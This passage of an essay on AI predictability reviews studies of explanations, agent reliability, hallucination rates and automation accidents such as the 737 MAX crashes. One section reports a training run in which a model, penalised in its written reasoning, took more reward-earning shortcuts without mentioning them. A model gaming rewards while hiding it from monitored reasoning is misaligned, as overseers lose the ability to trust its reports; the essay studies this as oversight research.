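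A simple system is a better choice than an opaque one when the gap in accuracy is small, as with COMPAS, or when users know something relevant that the system does not. It also helps when conditions are likely to change, because people who understand the system are more likely to notice that it no longer fits. If a failure could be catastrophic, simplicity matters because engineers can analyse the design, though a simple system is no improvement if the analysis shows that it is dangerous.

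People also have to be willing to use the system. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they follow an opaque system that is 95% accurate in a random half of their cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they follow an interpretable system that is 90% accurate in every case, they will be right 90% of the time. The opaque system would give better results only if doctors followed it in more than two-thirds of cases, so a hospital that wanted to use it might first need a trial to convince them.

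## Do explanations make an opaque system easier to predict?

Rudin would rather replace a black box than explain it, but a hospital that already uses one may want explanations to help its doctors predict what it will do. In experiments, explanations have mostly failed to help people do this. They have helped people predict a system's output in a few settings, but have done less to help them notice its errors. A language model's explanations of its own answers contain some information about what it will do next, though so far other models have used this information better than people have.

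### How to test an explanation

A system is *simulatable* if a person can predict its output on new cases, and an explanation makes it more simulatable if people predict better with the explanation than without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, people predict the system's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a slightly different input. For example, they might be told that a lending program turned down an applicant who earns £20,000, and asked whether it would also turn her down if she earned £30,000.

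Tests of whether explanations help people predict a system are easy to get wrong. Many explanations reveal the system's output, so people shown an explanation of the case they have to predict can read off the answer. People can also score well by working out the correct answer, because a good system usually gives it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by explaining only practice cases and balancing the cases the model got right against those it got wrong.

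The participants, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave over 2,100 responses. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs on new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated the predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The last two columns group the same responses by type of test instead of by task.

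| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME:** how much each feature counted, from a simple model fitted around the case | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| **Anchor:** a rule that nearly always gives the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| **Prototype:** the most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| **Decision boundary:** a few edits that would flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
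| **All four together** | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on income and prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these two results are uncertain, because twenty comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance, and the 95% interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. Students had also seen the examples once already, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test, so developers who choose an explanation by asking users which one they like may not get the most helpful one.

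### Predicting the output but missing the error

People may be able to predict what a system will output without knowing whether the output will be right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some people saw how much it added for each feature (a *clear* model), while others saw only its prediction (a black box).

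People who saw the clear model with two features were best at predicting its output. The test statistics from the first two experiments imply a large advantage, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But the clear model with eight features was harder to predict than the black boxes. Showing people all the workings of a complicated model seems to have overwhelmed them.

The researchers also included an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People with a clear model could see that figure, which was enough to spot the problem, yet they corrected the price less than people with a black box. The difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

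Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the model's workings to notice the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared among people who saw a note saying the apartment was unusual. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Both results suggest that users need a reason to look at the case as well as the model.

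### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. When the AI is much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their score, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

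Bansal and colleagues chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had an AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced its answer. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

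The averages don't show how the effect of the explanations depended on whether the AI was right. When the AI explained its chosen answer, people tended to do better if that answer was right. If it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and law questions than people who saw only the AI's confidence, but about 5% better on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes without help. An AI that is right 84% of the time gives about five right answers for every wrong one, so a one-point gain in people's accuracy when it is right offsets a five-point loss when it is wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could easily miss the harm, even though it needs its doctors to catch the AI's wrong answers.

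Similarly, the students in Dzindolet's study trusted a faulty aid more after hearing why it might err. An explanation is a kind of argument, and it can convince people of a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues tried to counter this by also showing people an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

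### Can language models explain themselves?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. The usual doubt is whether these explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer. But an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without being faithful. Suppose a lending program rejects people by postcode but gives low income as the reason. If poor people in the city tend to live in the rejected postcodes, someone who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly, but will be wrong about a rich applicant who lives in one of those postcodes.

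Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help with prediction. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then used a real record that differed in one or two details as the counterfactual case. Five other models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

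gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Reasoning written before the answer led to the same conclusion as explanations meant for the user.

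Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results come from models predicting models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Explanations that make a supervisor much more confident but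 barely more accurate are arguably worse than no explanations.

The volunteers' comments help show why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but not when that question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a vivid but irrelevant detail led people away from a correct guess. Hong and Roth also had language models make the same predictions, and the explanations helped the models much more than the volunteers. A model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, so Mayne and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to what people would gain.

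Whether explanations help also depends on the kind of behaviour being predicted. Heart disease records have a short list of features, and an explanation that names the important ones covers much of what a predictor needs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code that picked a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A second model had to predict whether a change like this would alter the behaviour.

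Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity and describe it in words. None improved its predictions, even though similar tools had helped researchers find habits that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. One tool explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

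Training worked better: after practice on such cases, models predicted changes in their own behaviour about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same examples did equally well, so the models did not seem to have any inside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues had found that models' own explanations were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones, and took this as a sign of self-knowledge. The two tests differ, so both findings may be right, but whether models have self-knowledge is still open. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write free-form explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

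### When written reasoning leaves things out

Developers can also read a model's reasoning to watch for misbehaviour, such as taking a *shortcut* that earns a reward in training without doing the task properly. For example, a program might pass its tests by recognising the test inputs. This monitoring depends on the reasoning continuing to reveal the model's shortcuts, and training can stop it from doing so.

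In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

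If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

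The accident also shows a weakness in judging explanations by past tests. A model's written reasoning might help people predict its behavior well this month but much less after another round of training. Readers could detect the change only by comparing the reasoning with what the model did.

### What to show users instead

Showing the system's confidence addresses the user's problem more directly than most explanations do, because it indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, the AI was wrong about 8 of the 50 reviews, and 7 of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident. A person who accepted its answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the low-confidence 25 without the AI's help, at their usual 82% accuracy, they would get about 20.5 right. Their total would be 89%, which is what people who were shown the AI's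 confidence actually scored.

This match doesn't prove that people used the display in this way. Everyone who had the AI's recommendation also saw its confidence, so the experiment could not measure the separate effect of showing confidence. The researchers had corrected the AI's confidence scores before the experiment because the original scores were badly calibrated. A display based on badly calibrated scores would lead users to check the wrong cases.

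A second option is to show how the system did on *similar past cases*. For example, a doctor might see that a program had been right about 60 of the last 100 patients over 80. As in the previous section, the difficulty is that someone must decide which cases count as similar. None of these experiments tests this option for single cases. The closest is the experiment on prototypes, which helped students with counterfactual predictions, but a prototype shows what the model does with a similar example, not how often the model is right.

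The third option, *teaching users where the system fails*, has the best evidence for making failures predictable. Experiments by Bagheri and Jamieson and by Stringham suggested that people who know a system's weaknesses are better at catching or anticipating its failures. The note about the odd apartment worked similarly, by drawing attention to a case the model was likely to get wrong.

The evidence for better *decisions* is weaker, since neither Stringham's lessons nor Masalonis's training clearly improved overall performance. Teaching also covers only failures that someone has already found, whereas a confidence score comes with every case, including untested kinds. Using both could partly fill the gaps in each, although a system can also give a high confidence score to a wrong answer of a kind that no tester has seen.

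## How predictable are current AI systems?

The accuracy of AI systems has improved faster than their predictability. Developers can forecast how a model's average error will fall as the model grows, and recent models estimate their own success rates better than older ones did. But both models and their users still find it hard to predict which particular tasks a model will fail.

### Testing agents for more than accuracy

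The most detailed evidence comes from the study of AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks:

- **GAIA** has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right.
- **τ-bench** simulates an airline's customer service. The agent changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. The team used 26 of the 50 tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

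Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and altered data formats. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures accuracy separately. It defines predictability as how well an agent's confidence matches its results. This differs from a user's ability to foresee failures, and the agent reports its confidence only after finishing the work. For example, an airline manager would learn that an agent was 40% confident about a refund only after the agent had issued it.

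### How the scores work

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance on every task. *Outcome consistency* is the score introduced earlier, (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*, averaged over all tasks. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent scores

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

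That figure assumes a very large number of runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, because a short lucky streak looks like consistency. The published scores therefore make erratic agents look slightly more consistent than they are.

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The erratic agent has only a 33% chance of solving a given task five times in a row (0.8⁵), but it will almost certainly solve it at least once in five attempts. A programmer who can rerun an agent until the code works might prefer the erratic one. An airline gets one attempt per customer, so either agent would fail a fifth of its customers, but staff could learn which requests not to give the steady agent.

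Three scores describe the agent's confidence. For *confidence calibration*, the researchers sort attempts into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of attempts in group) × |success rate − average confidence|.

*Discrimination* is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. If ties count as half, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The third score, 1 minus the Brier score, reflects both of the others.

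The table shows four imaginary agents that each succeed 80% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 100%** | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| **Always 80%** | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| **60% after a success, 50% after a failure** | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| **95% after a success, 30% after a failure** | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The agent that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find its failures. The agent that states 60% or 50% looks badly calibrated and gets a lower Brier-based score, yet a user who noticed the pattern could find every failure by checking the answers marked 50%. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier-based score in their overall measure, so a user who needs to catch failures has to check discrimination separately.

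Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when people reword their requests scores 0.9. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

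### Two years of small gains

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

This is more surprising than it may look, because Brier scores tend to improve as failures become rarer, even if an agent is no better at identifying them. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is not entirely independent of it.

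Consistency can fall as a model improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Some of the inconsistency in newer models may therefore come from progress on tasks that earlier models could not solve.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that small models fail many tasks on every run, which gives those tasks a perfect consistency score. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

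Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. They coped well with simulated faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, especially on GAIA. Users can see an error message, but they can't tell that "Friday AM" will cause trouble when "Friday morning" would not.

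Confidence calibration has clearly improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, but every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench. They were better calibrated on GAIA, where Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination improved less evenly. It generally got better on τ-bench, while on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse in some of the newest models. Even so, discrimination was higher on GAIA, where most agents' confidence was of some use in deciding which answers to accept. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was still no better than chance for this purpose, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The τ-bench results are quite uncertain because they come from only 26 tasks.

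If models had mainly learned to state lower confidence, one would expect better calibration without better discrimination. In the table, an agent that switches from always stating 100% to always stating 80% raises its calibration from 0.80 to 1 without identifying any failures.

Mistakes in a test can also make an agent look less predictable than it is. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The team found that nearly every agent had better predictability scores on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full set.

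No agent yet completes realistic tasks without ever failing, so the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway doesn't apply to current systems. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

The study covers only two kinds of task, with one set of tools for each, and other tools might give different results. It also predates GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better.

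### Can an agent have a failure rate?

In engineering, a reliability figure needs a definition of failure, a known range of demands and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents do not yet have any of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, such as changing a booking without checking who is calling. Users can ask a general assistant for almost anything, and the websites and tools it depends on keep changing. The researchers therefore offer their scores as a working substitute for a conventional failure rate.

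In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are more optimistic about the traditional methods. They agree that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability, but think engineers can define failure and operating conditions for a particular system and then collect evidence about it. That evidence applies only to the configuration tested, so if the developer changes the model, the instructions or a tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

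They also stress that a system can fail even when no single part seems to have failed. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

Their approach seems workable for an agent with a narrow job. An airline can list the refunds its agent may issue, decide what counts as a mistake, and count the mistakes. Doing this seems much harder for an assistant that both books flights and edits legal contracts.

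### Random and systematic errors

When an agent fails a task repeatedly, it may make the same mistake each time or a different one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the error in the model's average answer, and asking more times does not reduce it. *Variance* is how widely the answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

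For a single pass-or-fail test with success rate *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*, so the share of the error due to variance is *p*. That share is 80% for the erratic agent, which passes each task 80% of the time, and zero for the steady agent, which always fails the same tasks.

In one study, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 answered each question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random.

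Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones had a larger random share than shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. Harder questions do take longer, but difficulty therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Part of that rise may come from how the share is calculated. If a small model always fails a test and a larger one passes it 30% of the time, the random share goes from zero to 30%, even though the larger model is better.

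Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They conclude that failures on hard tasks will often look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from questions with known answers and models that have since been surpassed. They also point out that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias (consistent error) could come to dominate as the model improves.

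Random errors are harder for users to foresee than consistent ones, but easier to reduce. If the erratic agent answers a yes-or-no question five times and its errors are independent, a user who takes the majority answer will be right 94% of the time instead of 80%. Asking the steady agent five times does not improve accuracy. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, doubling the number of answers halved the variance but left the bias unchanged.

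Repeated runs also help the user spot some failures that nobody could foresee from one run. The erratic agent's five answers will all agree on about a third of questions, and when they do, they will be right 99.9% of the time. If they split three to two, the user knows to check.

This works only if the runs are independent and repeatable. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together, so a unanimous vote may be less reassuring than the calculation suggests. An agent also can't repeat an action such as issuing a refund and keep the most common result, although it could draft the refund five times before issuing it.

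### What people expect of a capable model

None of these measures shows whether a person can predict where a model will fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this in a 2024 *Nature* paper and argued that larger and more instructable language models had become less reliable. The models still made mistakes on tasks that people find easy, so users could not assume that a model would get an easy task right. Newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question.

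Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model get something right or wrong changes people's beliefs about where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these changes across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, which the researchers could predict with a language-processing program, but the models did not always succeed where people expected.

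As a result, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do *worse* than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes were expensive. An invented example shows how. Suppose a right answer earns £1 and a wrong one costs £9, so a model is worth using only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, nobody uses it, and nobody loses anything. A stronger model answers some difficult questions well, so people assume it is 95% accurate on easier ones. If it is really 85% accurate on those, they lose an average of

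0.15 × £9 − 0.85 × £1 = 50p

per question.

This is the reverse of what happened with the target-spotting aids, which people stopped trusting with hard targets after seeing them miss easy ones.

Both of these 2024 studies concern models that are now old. More accurate models make fewer mistakes of every kind, but people haven't necessarily become better at predicting the remaining ones. Hong and Roth's later experiment, in which volunteers struggled to predict GPT-4's answers, also used an old model, so there is little evidence on how well people can predict the failures of the latest systems.

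### How often models guess

A model can make its failures more predictable by admitting when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of 3,000 factual questions on subjects including law, health, science and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

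This is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. It is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Rates vary widely among the leading models. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

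A model can have a low rate without being good, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests that it is very small by current standards. Accuracy also matters, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, with 79% of questions right.

Fable's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and 9 that it declined or only partly answered, for a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Compare it with an imaginary cautious model that gets 60% right and has a guessing rate of 4%:

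| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 79 | 60 |
| **Wrong** | 12 | 1.6 |
| **Declined or partly answered** | 9 | 38.4 |
| **Right after the user looks up the last group, with 90% success** | 87 | 95 |

The cautious model gives the better final result because its user knows where nearly all the gaps are. But the user has to look up 38 answers instead of 9. Someone who can't look answers up, or doesn't have time to, would do better with Fable.

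The way developers test models helps explain why models guess. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the test, a benchmark that gives points for right answers and deducts none for wrong ones rewards a model for attempting every question. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A doctor would probably want a much higher threshold.

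Guessing rates can fall quickly when developers work on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate was later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy from the test, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the problem got worse.

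These rates don't directly measure how agents perform tasks. A model can easily decline a question about medieval history, but an agent halfway through a booking may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers should count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This is sensible as long as engineers also report how often it happens, because otherwise an agent that handed every case to a person would look perfect.

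### Forecasting failures

Average performance is the easiest aspect of an AI system to forecast. As Hägele and colleagues note, a language model's average error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −α, where *N* is the model's size and α is a constant that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 21% less error. A developer can use this forecast to decide whether to build the larger model, but a user can't tell from it whether that model will answer a particular tax question correctly.

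There are several ways to forecast success on a single task:

- **Ask the agent.** This is what Rabanser and colleagues did, because anyone can do it.
- **Ask another model** to read the record of the agent's work and judge it, which adds cost and delay.
- **Train a separate predictor** on past successes and failures. This requires many tasks with known results, and the predictor may not work for the next model.
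- **Examine the model's internal workings**, or the probabilities it gave to each word. Companies that sell access to their models often keep these hidden.

The modest discrimination in the agent study is therefore evidence about what ordinary users can learn by asking, but a developer with full access might do considerably better.

The length of a model's reasoning may be another useful sign. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was lower on questions that took more reasoning, and questions that took one size of Qwen3 a long time tended to take the other sizes a long time too. Reasoning length also predicted how random the errors would be better than model size did. A user could treat an unusually long run as a reason to check the agent's work before it takes its final step. However, the researchers did not test length as a warning sign, and some runs are long only because the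 task is long.

Until forecasts of individual failures improve, an AI system's suitability for a task depends largely on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely use AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person can review the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but may not be fit to work alone.

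## What has happened where people depend on automation in critical settings?

Accident investigators have described in detail what happens when people stop checking an automated system or cannot tell what it is doing. Field studies and trials let researchers count successes as well as failures. In the two best-documented accidents below, the automation did something that its designers could have explained but the people in charge did not expect.

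### A quiet failure on the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million. In its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a loose cable.

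The cable to the GPS antenna came apart within an hour or so of departure. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's software did not check for this change, so it went on steering by the estimated positions while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at about half a mile an hour. The officers noticed nothing for nearly 34 hours. (Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low.)

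The ship had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions always agreed.

In the past, when something interfered with the satellite signal, the map on the radar display jumped about and this alarm usually sounded. The officers had learned from this to expect GPS failures to be hard to miss. Their prediction was right for signal interference, but they had no experience of a failure caused by a loose cable.

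The NTSB also suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have led the officers to think they no longer needed two independent sources of position. They had a second source, a radio system called Loran-C, which showed the right position when the captain checked it after the grounding. The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could not reveal a GPS error.

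The officers also interpreted other evidence based on the GPS position. One of them saw a buoy on the radar when and where he expected to see the one at the entrance to the shipping lane, and did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The next officer on watch told the captain that he had seen the second buoy in the lane. He hadn't, but the GPS showed the ship on course.

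The receiver's manufacturer knew what the receiver would do without a signal, and had designed it to mark its data as invalid. The autopilot's manufacturer expected any device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. The receiver's manufacturer could therefore have predicted the failure, but the autopilot's manufacturer and the crew could not.

### Automation surprises

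Pilots often have similar misunderstandings about their autopilots, and usually discover them in time. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call it an *automation surprise* when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Surprises are most likely when the crew only partly understands the automation, and it acts without an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

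On the Boeing 737-300, a programmed descent would not begin unless the pilots had also selected a lower altitude on a separate panel. If they forgot, the plane would fly past the point where it should have started down.

The autopilot follows a fixed rule here, and an engineer who knew the rule would not be surprised. Because nothing has broken, the episode may not be counted as a failure. Woods and Sarter report that designers often responded to such events by pointing out that the system had "performed as designed". They also found that crews usually noticed the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, not the displays, which can leave little time to recover.

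### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa and killed 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how it worked. MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

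On both flights, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading. On the Lion Air flight, it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes.

These pilots could hardly have predicted what MCAS would do. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes Indonesia's investigators as saying that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned it. What pilots knew about the 737 could also mislead them. If a faulty autopilot pushed the nose down, pulling back on the control column would cut off the stabiliser motor. But Boeing had disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back.

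Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling back would help. The aircraft seemed to the pilot to behave at random, although its designers could predict its behaviour completely.

Boeing had also failed to predict how the pilots would respond. In its safety assessment, the company assumed that they would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and follow the standard procedure. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings at the same time, as both crews did.

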